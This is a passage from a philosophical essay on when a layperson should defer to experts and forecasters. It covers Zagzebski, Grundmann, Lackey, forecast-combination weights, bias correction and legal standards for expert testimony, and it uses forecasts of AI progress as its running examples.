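The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied this account to belief in a 2012 book. Under her main condition, which Keren quotes in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, a layperson may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that believing what this person believes is more likely to give her a true belief, and spare her a false one, than working out the answer herself. In a second version, which Lackey quotes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, the test is instead which belief would better survive the layperson's own careful reflection.

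Both versions compare the authority only with the layperson herself, and neither sets a minimum level of reliability. Jäger (2022), in an overview also titled *Epistemic Authority*, agrees that authority requires no general threshold of accuracy. A grandmother can be an authority on how fish breathe for her young grandchild without being an expert on fish. However, Jäger does require the authority to be substantially more accurate than the layperson. Someone right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone right 78% of the time.

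Zagzebski also takes from Raz her central argument for replacing one's own reasons with an authority's opinion, instead of just adding that opinion to them. The argument is based on track records. Suppose an expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a layperson on 60%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44% of the questions, and the expert will be right in 73% of those disagreements. The layperson will be right 80% of the time if she always adopts the expert's answer, but only 75% of the time if she keeps her own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements.

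Zagzebski found a parallel in experiments in which rats and people guessed which of two lights would flash. When the green light flashed 75% of the time, rats always chose green and were right 75% of the time. People chose green about 75% of the time. If their guesses were unrelated to the flashes, they would be right only about 62.5% of the time.

### Right less than half the time

The track record argument also supports copying much less reliable forecasters. If a forecaster is right 40% of the time and a layperson 30%, the layperson will be right more often by adopting all the forecaster's answers. Grundmann disagrees with this conclusion because he thinks laypeople should defer to experts but not to someone who is right less than half the time, so his definition of an expert includes a threshold. He makes a similar point in *Preemptive Authority* with two philosophy students, one averaging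 a C and the other a D. The C student is better but is not an expert, even relative to the D student.

Grundmann's argument works for yes-or-no questions if both answers are equally likely beforehand and the forecaster is as likely to be right when the answer is yes as when it is no. Under those assumptions, if a forecaster who is right 40% of the time says yes, there is a 60% chance that the answer is no. A layperson who is right 30% of the time would be right 70% of the time if she reversed her own guesses, compared with 60% if she reversed the forecaster's. When both are right less than half the time, the more reliable person's answers are less informative because they are closer to chance.

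A layperson who knew all these figures would reverse her own guesses instead of copying the forecaster's. The danger of wrongly deferring to the forecaster is greater if she knows only which of them is more reliable, which is all she could learn from a tournament ranking.

The argument fails if the errors are mostly of one kind. Suppose a forecaster considers 100 possible AI incidents, of which 10 happen. The forecaster warns of all 10, but also of 63 of the 90 that don't happen. This forecaster is right only 37% of the time, yet a layperson would be foolish to believe the opposite of each forecast. A warning raises the chance of an incident from 10% to about 14%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to zero.

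It also fails if there are many possible answers, as in the earlier example of naming one of ten equally likely years. In that case, a forecaster who is usually wrong can still provide strong evidence. If a forecaster who is right 40% of the time names 2031, the chance of 2031 rises from 10% to 40%. If the forecaster's mistakes fall evenly on the other nine years, the chance of each of those drops to under 7%.

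But a layperson who believed outright that the event would happen in 2031 would probably be mistaken. Grundmann's argument therefore conflates two standards. An opinion counts as evidence for an answer only if it makes that answer more likely than it was before, and it justifies believing the answer outright only if it makes the answer more likely than not. If there are two equally likely answers, a forecaster must be right more than half the time to meet either standard. If there are ten, the forecaster must be right more than 10% of the time to meet the first and more than 50% of the time to meet the second. A forecaster who is right 40% of the time about the year meets only the first standard, so a layperson could reasonably assign 2031 a probability of 40% but could not reasonably believe that the event will happen then.

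### Suspending judgement

A layperson can suspend judgement instead of accepting an unreliable forecaster's answer or relying on her own, and Keren argues that Zagzebski's condition leaves out this option. In Keren's example, Al is very likely to get a question wrong on his own, and Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to get it wrong. Under Zagzebski's condition, Al should believe Sue. But he could hardly justify a claim to know the answer by saying that his other methods were even less reliable.

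According to Keren, Zagzebski acknowledges that an authority who is more likely to be right than the layperson may still be "not very likely to get the truth either", so her condition needs to be qualified. Keren objects that Zagzebski does not say what else is required.

Keren traces the problem to Raz's original example, in which a financial expert advises someone on whether to sell shares. Someone who makes no decision keeps the shares, so there are only two options, and following the better judge is the best policy. With beliefs there is a third option, which is to suspend judgement. Keren adds that even with a good expert, a layperson could avoid some false beliefs by doing this when the two disagree.

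With a good expert, however, this policy loses many true beliefs. If the layperson adopts every answer of the expert who is right 80% of the time, she has 80 true beliefs and 20 false ones per 100 questions. If she suspends judgement whenever they disagree, she has 48 true beliefs and 8 false ones. She avoids 12 false beliefs but loses 32 true ones, so the policy is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a true belief is good. The policy looks even worse when she gives probabilities. In the disagreements, answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, while putting 80% on the expert's answer gives a better score of 0.20.

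Suspending judgement is better than copying the available forecaster when that forecaster is poor. In the earlier example, copying forecaster A improves the layperson's score from 0.40 to 0.30, but answering 50% to every question improves it to 0.25. Zagzebski's condition, read as a choice between the layperson's own forecasts and A's, implies that the layperson should copy A.

Defenders of Zagzebski can reply that suspending judgement is one way of working out what to believe. A layperson who thinks carefully about a question may realise that she has no good grounds for an answer. We should then compare A's 0.30 with the 0.25 she would score by answering 50%, and A's score is worse. On this reading, a comparative condition already includes a threshold, because nobody should defer to a forecaster who does worse than a constant 50%. This is a good reply, but defenders who give it concede that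 beating the layperson's actual forecasts is not enough. They also assume that she recognises how bad those forecasts are, and someone who regularly puts 80% on the wrong answer probably doesn't.

Another reply is that people often have to act, whatever they believe. A student deciding whether to train as a translator can't wait until 2035 to see what AI does to the profession. If A's favoured answers are right 64% of the time and her own 40%, she has good reason to act on A's. Raz's argument applies directly to this kind of choice. But she can act on A's answer without believing it or sharing A's 90% confidence in it.

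Keren's own solution is that the layperson must have grounds for thinking that the authority has good reasons. A government can give drivers a reason to keep to the left simply by ordering them to, but a forecaster can't create a good reason to expect rapid AI progress just by predicting it. Good reasons must already exist for the layperson to rely on second-hand. This too is a kind of threshold, since having good reasons is different from having better reasons than someone else. It can even apply to forecasts about 2100, for which nobody has a track record, but a layperson may find it as hard to judge a forecaster's reasons as to answer the question herself.

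### Losing one's own reasons without gaining new ones

Another defence of pre-emption relies on how experts use evidence, not on their track records. In a workshop abstract titled *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann argue that learning of an authority's belief typically gives a layperson a reason to adopt that belief and a reason to think that someone has already evaluated her own evidence better than she can.

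The second reason is an undercutting defeater, a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence. Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who believes that some widgets are red because they look red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that a red light is shining on them. Fred can no longer rely on how the widgets look, although he hasn't learned that they are another colour.

In Grundmann's chapter, the two effects come from different parts of his definition of an expert. The expert's sufficient competence gives the layperson a reason to believe the expert, and the expert's superior evidence and reasoning undercut the layperson's own reasons.

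*Preemptive Authority* gives the example of Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday view that two events either happen at the same time or don't. Her experience supports that view, but Einstein had the same kind of experience and had already taken it into account. If Sara weighs her experience against his conclusion, she counts the same evidence twice and will probably end up with a less rational opinion than his. This argument depends on Einstein's being good at physics, not just better at it than Sara. If he had also handled the evidence badly, moving away from his opinion might have brought her closer to the truth.

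Grundmann limits the argument to cases that meet three conditions, which he thinks laypeople's dealings with experts typically do. Forecasts about AI may often fail them:

- The layperson must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks. A working translator may know things about her clients that an AI researcher doesn't.
- She must have no reason to think that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the expert's field. An AI researcher who predicts new laws has to rely on views about politics.
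- She must have no reason to think that the same evidence rationally supports more than one answer. The LEAP experts disagreed widely about when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Some of them may simply have been wrong, but a layperson could reasonably suspect that the evidence allowed a range of answers.

We can also infer from the two-part explanation what to do about a relative expert, someone who is better than laypeople but below the bar. Suppose a layperson believes that AI will not replace most translators by 2035, because a translation app made a silly mistake last week. A has studied the error rates of hundreds of systems and gives replacement a 90% chance. A's superior evidence should make the layperson doubt that one silly mistake shows much, but A's record is too poor to give her good reason to believe the forecast. She is left without a good reason for either view, so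 she should suspend judgement, which the scores also support.

A forecaster as poor as A can still undercut a layperson's reasons, even if disagreeing with A is not a mistake. If A has more evidence than the layperson, reasons better from it, and still does worse than a constant forecast of 50%, the layperson has good grounds to doubt that her smaller share of the evidence settles the question.

A more serious problem is that competence comes in degrees. A's favoured answers are right more often than not, which gives her some reason to move towards A's view. The inference is more convincing about what she should believe outright than about what probability she should assign.

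### Experts as advisers

Lackey rejects pre-emption even for very good experts. She thinks laypeople should treat an expert as an adviser and weigh the expert's testimony as evidence along with everything else they know. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way. They often hear experts from both sides, and the court expects them to reach a verdict on all the evidence. Lackey allows that an expert's testimony may sometimes be strong enough to practically settle a question, but she thinks laypeople should never exclude their own reasons altogether.

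One of Lackey's objections to pre-emption is that it leaves people unable to reject outrageous advice. If a doctor recommends taking 4,000 pills an hour, and the doctor's opinion has replaced all the patient's own reasons, she has no reason left to reject the advice. Grundmann replies that pre-emption replaces only reasons within the expert's subject. The patient can still use other evidence, such as the fact that other doctors disagree. He adds that some judgements that sound outrageous to laypeople are true. In AI forecasting, for example, a 2021 prediction that the best MATH score would reach 50% within a year would have sounded absurd, but it would have been right.

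Disagreement between experts is a harder problem for pre-emption. A layperson can't adopt both the XPT superforecasters' 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the XPT experts' 6%. Lackey asks what the layperson could use to choose between them if each group's opinion replaces her other reasons. On the adviser model, the layperson can treat both figures as evidence.

Lackey also questions the track record argument. A layperson who gives the expert's opinion enough weight that it always outweighs her own reasons will be right as often as one who ignores her own reasons. Lackey thinks the layperson could do better by following the expert except when she is certain that the expert is wrong. That is true only if her certainty is a good sign of the expert's mistakes. If it is, she is the better judge of those questions, and a defender of pre-emption can say that the expert had no authority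 over her on them.

Pre-emptive deference needs the combined definition, or at least a threshold, because someone who gives up her own reasons depends entirely on the expert being right. The adviser model can work with something close to the comparative definition. Lackey denies that a wholly unreliable person is an expert, but she treats reliability as only one of an adviser's qualities. Others include explaining a subject clearly and answering questions well, which laypeople can judge even when they can't tell who is right. These qualities are a risky guide to a forecaster's accuracy because, as Grundmann points out, a quack may argue as well as a real expert, or better.

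The adviser model still needs a low threshold, because an adviser's opinions must contain some information. Suppose laypeople are right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely, and a forecaster is right exactly half the time, whichever answer is correct. The forecaster is an expert under the comparative definition, but hearing the forecaster's opinion leaves the probability of each answer at 50%.

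## How much weight to give a forecaster who is better than you but still poor

For forecasts of a date, there is a formula for how far a layperson should move towards a forecaster's view.

Suppose she expects AI to replace most translators in 2040, and a forecaster expects it in 2032. Assume both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither person tends to be early or late. Her typical error on such questions, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is *L* years, and the forecaster's is *E* years. The correlation between their errors is *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

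If she gives weight *w* to the forecaster's date and 1 − *w* to her own, the average squared error of the result is

*w*²*E*² + (1 − *w*)²*L*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rLE*

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

weight on the forecaster = (*L*² − *rLE*) / (*L*² + *E*² − 2*rLE*)

Bates and Granger proposed this method for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces their example, in which two methods of predicting airline traffic had average squared errors of 196 and 188. A simple average of the two forecasts lowered the error to 150.

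The table shows the result for a layperson with a typical error of 4 years and a forecaster with a typical error of 3.

| Correlation between their errors | Best weight on the forecaster | Typical error of the combined date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.4 years |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 2.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.9 years |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3 years |

She should settle on about 2035 if their errors are unrelated, and adopt the forecaster's date if the errors have a correlation of 0.75. The weight on the forecaster's date reaches 1 when *r* equals *E*/*L*, which happens if her error is the forecaster's error plus some unrelated error of her own. Her estimate then adds no information to the forecaster's. This case is the statistical counterpart of Grundmann's argument for pre-emption, in which the expert has already taken the layperson's evidence into account.

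She will rarely know these numbers, but a rough weight is often good enough. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, any weight on the forecaster from 0.50 to 0.78 keeps the typical error at 2.5 years or less. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) discusses why a simple average often beats weights estimated from past data. One reason is that the possible gain from the best weights is often smaller than the loss from estimating them badly. But when the errors are unrelated, a simple average beats copying the forecaster only if her typical error is less than about 1.7 times the forecaster's.

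### Whose number to use and how confident to be

If both errors were ten times larger, the layperson's typical error would be 40 years and the forecaster's would be 30. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight would still be 0.64, because the formula depends only on the ratio between the errors and on their correlation. She should still settle on about 2035, but the typical error of that date would be 24 years instead of 2.4.

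The size of the errors changes what she can conclude. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and she has no other information. The chance that AI replaces most translators before 2040 is then about 98% with the smaller errors, but only about 34% with the larger ones, after ruling out dates that have already passed. A student choosing a career could plan around the first figure but not the second.

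The layperson should therefore decide whose number to use by relative reliability, which the comparative definition covers. Her confidence in that number should depend on the forecaster's absolute reliability, which is the subject of the threshold definition. A forecaster with a typical error of 30 years would fail any threshold useful for career planning, but the layperson would still be right to give that forecaster's date more weight than her own.

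The weight also depends on the accuracy of the person asking. A translator whose own typical error was 2 years would give a forecaster with a typical error of 3 years a weight of only 0.31, even if the forecaster easily outperformed the public.

### Adding a simple rule

A simple rule can also reduce a forecaster's weight, even if the forecaster is as reliable as before relative to laypeople. Suppose a trend rule for predicting the date has a typical error of 2 years, and its errors are unrelated to either person's. The forecaster's weight is about 0.64 when combined with the layperson alone, but 0.31 when combined with the rule alone. If the layperson combines all three sources, the best weights are 0.59 for the rule, 0.26 for the forecaster and 0.15 for her own forecast.

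The forecaster is still useful. The rule alone has an error of 2 years. Adding the forecaster reduces it to 1.7, and adding the layperson as well reduces it to 1.5. These gains depend on the forecaster knowing something the rule leaves out. If the forecaster starts from the same trend as the rule and adds only unrelated mistakes, the correlation between the forecaster's errors and the rule's is 0.67, and the forecaster's best weight is zero.

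The same is true of probabilities. Forecaster B has a Brier score of 0.22 and the trend rule 0.20. Averaging two sets of forecasts gives a score equal to the average of their two scores minus a quarter of the average squared gap between the forecasts. If B and the rule typically differ by 30 percentage points, averaging them gives 0.21 − 0.0225, or about 0.19, which beats both. The averaged forecasts beat the rule whenever the typical gap is more than 20 points.

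Even A, who does worse than a constant 50%, deserves some weight. The answers to which A assigns 90% are right only 64% of the time. A layperson who knows this should assign them 64%, which gives a score of 0.23. This is the same as giving A's forecast a weight of 0.35 and the constant 50% a weight of 0.65.

### When to trust another person's probabilities

A's 90% is useful only after the layperson corrects it. When would she do well to use someone's probabilities uncorrected? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, prove a general result about this. They assume a finite set of possible situations, in each of which the expert has definite probabilities. The layperson may not know what these are, but she knows her own probabilities. The following three conditions are then equivalent:

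- For every choice among a finite set of options, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities decide as by choosing any one option herself.
- For every quantity *X* and every number *t*, if she learns only that the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*, her own estimate becomes at least *t*. Dorst and colleagues call this Total Trust.
- For every quantity, she expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, with a tie only if she is certain that the two estimates are the same.

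A measure is reasonable in this sense if, whatever probabilities a person has, she expects her own estimate to score better than any other particular number. The proof also requires the score to be absolutely continuous in the estimate, which rules out sudden jumps. To apply the conditions to an event, let *X* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

In one of their examples, a layperson is split 50–50 between two possibilities. She knows that the expert will give 90% to the first if it is true and 80% to the second if it is true. Either way, the expert will be closer to the truth than she is, so she should let the expert decide.

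A better expected Brier score does not guarantee Total Trust, as another of their examples shows. A layperson gives an event a 40% chance and thinks a forecaster is equally likely to say 90% or 40%. If the forecaster says 90%, she will raise her estimate to 80%, and if the forecaster says 40%, she will lower it to zero. She expects the forecaster to score 0.165 and herself to score 0.24, where lower is better. But Total Trust fails because hearing 90% moves her only to 80%. A bet that wins 1 if the event happens and loses 6 if it doesn't is worth taking only if the chance is above about 86%. A forecaster who says 90% would take that bet, but at 80% she would expect it to lose 0.4.

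The result favours the comparative definition in one respect, since none of the three conditions sets a minimum level of accuracy. A forecaster who moves a layperson only from 50% to 51% can satisfy them, if the 51% is justified. But the conditions compare the forecaster with the layperson herself, and the comparison must hold for every decision and every reasonable measure. A forecaster can easily outperform most people on average and still fail because of overconfidence, as A does for anyone who knows A's record. The conditions also concern what the layperson expects, so they could hold for someone who has been taken in by a phrenologist.

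A layperson may want to trust a forecaster on one subject only. The equivalence between trust and expected accuracy also holds for a single quantity, provided that trust covers both learning that the forecaster's estimate is at least *t* and learning that it is at most *t*. Dorst and colleagues report that willingness to let the forecaster make decisions that depend on a single question implies trust, but they only conjecture that trust implies this willingness.

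You can trust a forecaster without adopting her exact forecast. *Local Trust*, an informal explanation of the result, describes a layperson who thinks there is a 40% chance of rain. If she learns that a forecaster called Alice gives at least 75%, she moves to 75%. If she learns that Alice gives exactly 75%, she moves only to 70%, because Alice is slightly overconfident at that level. The layperson would rather use Alice's probabilities than her original 40%, but she does better still by combining Alice's forecast with what she knows about Alice.

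### Errors that forecasters share

Consulting more forecasters helps less when their errors are correlated. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that a group of dependent experts is worth the same as an equal or smaller number of independent ones. Suppose each forecaster has a typical error of 3 years and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Averaging a hundred of them gives an error of 2.1 years, about the same as averaging two forecasters with unrelated errors. Wide agreement among AI forecasters may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

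A shared bias is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. Forecasters and the public have both mostly underestimated AI test scores, so they may both predict dates that are too late. Suppose the layperson and the forecaster both tend to be five years late, and also have unrelated errors of 4 and 3 years. The layperson's overall error is then 6.4 years and the forecaster's is 5.8. The best combination still gives the forecaster a weight of 0.64, but its error is 5.5 years, compared with 2.4 without the bias. Even if the layperson averaged the predictions of thousands of people with the same bias, the result would be five years late.

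If she doesn't know about the bias, she will use the right weight but be far too confident in the result. An unbiased source would help more than another forecaster with the same bias. If the trend rule is unbiased and has an unrelated error of 2 years, it should get a weight of 0.88, and the two people's combined estimate should get 0.12.

### Correcting forecasts by their past errors

The layperson could also subtract five years from both dates. If the bias continues, this brings the combined error back down to 2.4 years. But if the bias has disappeared, both dates will be five years too early. The full correction helps only if the remaining bias is more than two and a half years.

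A partial correction is safer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the five-year bias continues and a 40% chance that it has disappeared. Subtracting three years leaves an average squared bias of 6, compared with 10 for the full correction and 15 for none. If the chance that the bias continues is only 30%, the full correction is worse than no correction, and the best correction is a year and a half.

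Economic forecasts provide the most evidence about whether such corrections work. Liu and Vasnev tested a simple one on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of American economists. They added half of the last quarter's error to the economists' average forecast for the next quarter. Between 1969 and 2025, this reduced the typical error for economic output by about 10%, but it made almost no difference for inflation. For unemployment, it reduced the error by 14% when the COVID period was excluded and increased it by 16% when that period was included. A forecaster who relies on the correction can't exclude such upheavals in advance.

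Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested whether published findings of bias could have improved economic forecasts using only the information available at the time. Most could not, and correcting for them would have made errors larger. The two notable exceptions were that professional forecasts of interest rates had a stable average bias, and that individual forecasts were consistently too far from the group average. The second supports moving a lone forecaster's number towards the average of other forecasters.

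A bias can also fade after people have identified it. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* describes Tabor's research with Roman Frydman on inflation forecasts. In the 1970s, when forecasters raised their average forecast by one percentage point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by about 1.1 points, although this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. From 1980 to 2019, the excess was only 0.07 points. Someone who learned to correct for this bias in the 1970s and kept making the same correction would have overcorrected for decades.

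The evidence on AI is much thinner, and it is conflicting. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives a more mixed account of the 2023 results than *The AI Risk Spectrum* does. Hypermind forecasters, who had badly underestimated progress the year before, did so again on MMLU. In mid-2022 their median forecast for the following summer was 72.5%. Adding half of the previous year's 10.5-point miss would have raised it to about 78%, closer to the result. But Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH, made after seeing the first year's results, was slightly too high, and adding half of the previous year's 38-point miss would have made it much worse.

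A correction also has to suit the question. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Adding 20 points to every benchmark forecast would have reduced the error on OSWorld, but it would have turned a nearly perfect forecast of 40% on FrontierMath into 60%, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified into an impossible 108%. The forecast for public concern about AI was already too high, so raising it would have made it worse. Company leaders have tended to predict dates that were too early, so their predictions need the opposite correction to most researchers'.

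A correction is most justified when the same people have repeatedly made the same kind of error on similar questions and have not changed their methods. Even then, the numbers above support correcting for only part of the past error. Forecasts from people who have already adjusted need less correction, or none. Todd reports that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes that made his forecasts too slow, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. A layperson who moved those later forecasts further in the same direction would correct the same mistakes twice.

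## Whether the dispute is only about the word "expert"

A layperson can work out how much weight to give a forecaster from the typical size of her own errors and the forecaster's, and how correlated those errors are. She doesn't need to decide whether the forecaster is an expert. If people who define "expert" differently would all do the same calculation, perhaps they disagree only about how to use the word.

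Goldman comes close to this view, since he calls "expert" a fluid term whose criteria vary with the context. Scholz prefers to list symptoms of expertise. *Expertise: A Practical Explication* (Quast, 2016) explains that Scholz takes the idea of a symptom from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, for whom a symptom is neither necessary nor sufficient for a condition but makes it more likely in combination with other features. Outperforming the public might be one symptom of expertise in forecasting, and beating the trend rule another. A and B would both have the first symptom and lack the second, and nobody would have to say whether one symptom is enough.

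Quast thinks this conclusion is premature. People's varied uses of a word don't show that no single account is possible, since such an account is meant to replace an inexact term with a more exact one. A medical symptom is evidence of a disease, so anyone who lists symptoms of expertise also has to say what they are symptoms of. If the answer is reliability, a long forecasting record measures it more directly than a list of symptoms does.

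### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for verbal disputes, in which people seem to disagree about the world only because they disagree about what a word means. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Anyone who knows how both moved knows all the relevant facts, so whether the man goes round the squirrel depends only on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

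Chalmers tests for this by banning the disputed word and asking the parties to state something they still disagree about. That disagreement must be part of the original one, so that settling it would lead reasonable people to settle the original too. If they can't find one, the dispute was verbal, unless the language has no other words for the subject. That exception doesn't apply here, because people can still discuss scores, reliability and trust without the word "expert".

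The table applies the test to forecaster A, who scores 0.30, with the bar set at 0.25.

| Claim about A, without the word "expert" | Defender of the comparative definition | Defender of a bar |
|---|---|---|
| A is more reliable about AI than most people | Agrees | Agrees |
| A scores worse than someone who always says 50% | Agrees | Agrees |
| A's forecasts deserve some weight | Can agree | Can agree |
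| A layperson should adopt A's forecasts in place of her own reasons | Agrees, if persuaded by Zagzebski's condition | Disagrees, if persuaded by Grundmann |

Only the dispute about deference remains, and it is part of the original dispute for some philosophers but not for others. It is part of the dispute between Coady and Grundmann, so they disagree about more than the word "expert". If Grundmann came to believe that laypeople should defer to anyone more reliable than themselves, he would lose his main reason for requiring a threshold. Coady would have to reconsider his definition if he thought laypeople would do better to ignore people who are merely much better informed than their neighbours.

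Weiss and Shanteau call the best performers experts whether or not anyone should copy them. They could agree with Goldman about whom to trust, and how far, and still use the word "expert" differently. Chalmers notes that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another.

Chalmers argues that once people agree on everything else about A, whether A is really an expert is only a question about how the word is used, and nothing outside language depends on the answer. On this view, Democritus and the best physician of the eighth century are useful examples mainly as evidence of how people use the word "expert". If two historians agree about what the physician knew and whether his patients would have been better off resting, they will learn nothing more about him by arguing over whether he was an expert.

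But Chalmers also says that words sometimes matter. The meaning of "murder" matters in court, and calling something "torture" changes people's attitudes to it. "Expert" matters in both ways, since courts have rules about expert witnesses and calling someone an expert encourages people to trust them.

### Defining experts by the help they give

Chalmers suggests asking what role a word should play and then what can play it. Goldman's 2018 paper starts with a role. Under the definition he labels CAP, which Croce quotes, an expert is someone who can pass on distinctive knowledge or skills to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks they could not manage alone.

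Whether A gives this kind of help depends on the problem. A can help a layperson work out which of two outcomes is more likely, but the layperson's forecasts would be better if they said 50% than if they adopted A's probabilities. If someone already knows how to extend a trend, B can help them only by adding something the trend leaves out. People who disagree about the threshold for expertise can therefore disagree in the same way about what counts as help.

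Quast's similar but stricter account defines an expert as an authority who is competent enough to perform difficult services reliably, creditably and accurately, and who has a particular responsibility for them. This excludes someone who merely does less badly than the client would. "Competent enough" still needs a standard, but the client's purpose can set one, as the cost of the check did in the fraud example.

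Croce objects that CAP leaves out some experts. A chemist may make important discoveries but be unable to tell what a layperson doesn't understand, or to pitch an explanation at the right level. CAP also includes too many people, such as a friend who has just taken an introductory Portuguese course and can help a complete beginner. Grundmann adds that even someone largely incompetent in a subject may be able to pass on a few true beliefs about it.

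The first objection is weaker for forecasting than for chemistry, because a forecaster who explains things badly can still publish a useful number. The second is at least as strong, because someone who has just read that a company postponed its next model can improve a friend's forecast of the release date without any skill at forecasting.

Grundmann also rejects Croce's alternative, which defines experts by their capacity to advance their subject. A logician who writes proofs in a notation nobody else can read may be an expert without being able to advance logic. Mathematicians have greatly advanced biology without being experts in it. Similarly, Glenn Brier's scoring method has helped people study forecasts about AI, but that doesn't make Brier an expert on AI.

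Grundmann concludes that informing laypeople and advancing a subject are things experts typically do, not what makes them experts. If so, we can't use either role to determine what "expert" means now. People could still decide to use the word for whoever plays a particular role, but they would have to choose between the best person available to ask and someone whose answer is safe to adopt.

### Expert witnesses in American courts

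Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts, combines a comparative standard with an absolute one. Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, traces the rule's history up to the amendment that took effect in December 2023. The party calling a witness who is qualified as an expert must now show that each of the following is more likely than not:

- The witness's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact.
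- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

The first condition is partly comparative, because a witness who knows no more than the jurors is unlikely to help them. The others don't depend on what the jurors know. Saks describes how fire investigators relied for decades on nearly two dozen supposed signs of arson, until tests showed that the signs could not distinguish deliberate fires from accidental ones. The investigators presumably knew far more about fires than most jurors did, but this part of their testimony had no reliable basis.

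Under the rule, a court can accept that witnesses are highly qualified in their field and still exclude their testimony because the field is unreliable. The Supreme Court gave astrology as an example of such a field in 1999. Judges therefore don't have to decide whether the best astrologer counts as an expert.

*Mind the Analytical Gap!* (Haack, 2017) explains that the original 1975 rule required only that a qualified expert's knowledge would "assist" the court, and that some lawyers thought relevance was enough. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that this requirement implied that the testimony must also be reliable. A defender of CAP could argue for a minimum standard of reliability in the same way, by saying that unreliable answers don't help.

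Haack's next point is that any such requirement faces a problem, because reliability comes in degrees but a judge must either admit testimony or exclude it. The Law Commission for England and Wales once proposed admitting expert evidence only if it was "sufficiently reliable", and Haack remarks that "sufficiently" offers no real guidance. Grundmann's phrase "sufficiently competent" has the same problem.

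American judges have set very different thresholds for admitting expert testimony. In 1994, an appeals court held that an expert's grounds had to be good but not perfect, since otherwise a party would have to prove its case twice, first to get the testimony admitted and then at trial. A year later, another court excluded experts who did not claim that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Haack objects that this required each witness to provide enough evidence to win the case. A forecast can likewise be worth hearing even if it would not justify a firm belief by itself.

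The legal scholar Dale Nance (2003), in *Reliability and the Admissibility of Experts*, recommends a comparative test in which judges ask whether the party calling the expert could reasonably have obtained more reliable expertise. The test compares the expert with other available experts, not with laypeople.

Faigman, in *Expert Evidence in Flatland*, replies that a continuous scale can have a threshold, as temperature does at the freezing point of water, and that crystal-ball predictions fall below any reasonable minimum. He argues that judges should ask whether better evidence *should* be available, because researchers may not do the necessary work until courts demand it. Similarly, AI forecasters have little reason to find out whether they can beat a trend rule if clients hire whoever tops the rankings.

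The comparison with freezing is less convincing, because water changes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit but nothing comparable happens to a forecaster whose score crosses 0.25. Courts need a threshold because they have to make yes-or-no decisions, as do companies deciding whether to hire a forecaster. A layperson doesn't need one if they can give a forecast partial weight, such as 0.3.

Even courts have the intermediate option of limiting what an expert may say. One purpose of the 2023 amendment was to stop experts from overstating their conclusions. Saks cites an FBI study which found that specialists in microscopic hair comparison had exaggerated their findings more than 90% of the time. A judge applying the same principle to A might let A say which outcome is more likely, but not that it has a 90% chance.

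### Whether "expert" should mean "trust this person"

Newspaper readers have no judge to impose such limits. If a headline says that an expert gives some AI breakthrough a 90% chance, many readers may accept the figure without question. Saks reports a long-standing fear that jurors give expert testimony too much weight, although some scholars doubt that they do. If newspaper readers also give experts too much weight, calling A an expert encourages them to share A's overconfidence. This is a practical argument for reserving the word "expert" for people who meet a threshold, whatever the word means now.

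The argument depends on what readers would do otherwise. If they would rely on their own guesses, copying A still makes their forecasts more accurate, so refusing to call A an expert could do harm.

In a 2025 exchange about a closer connection between expertise and trust, Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik discuss expertise on matters that affect the public, such as whether children aged 12 to 15 should have been vaccinated against COVID-19. Britain's vaccination committee advised against it, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it. As Watson presents their view, an expert is someone whose features warrant trusting them as an expert, and nobody has expert authority without the public's trust. They recommend that experts earn this trust through humility, honesty and openness about uncertainty.

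Watson points out that if people had to be trusted to be experts, the public could never distrust an expert, since anyone it distrusted would not be one. He therefore interprets the three authors as claiming that only an expert's authority, not their expertise, depends on how the public sees them. He rejects this view too, because he thinks training, independent review and the scrutiny of other specialists can establish authority without the public's approval. In 1995, for example, Shell planned to sink a disused oil installation, the Brent Spar, but dismantled it on land after environmental groups objected. Later analysis, which all parties accepted, found that sinking it would have been better for the environment.

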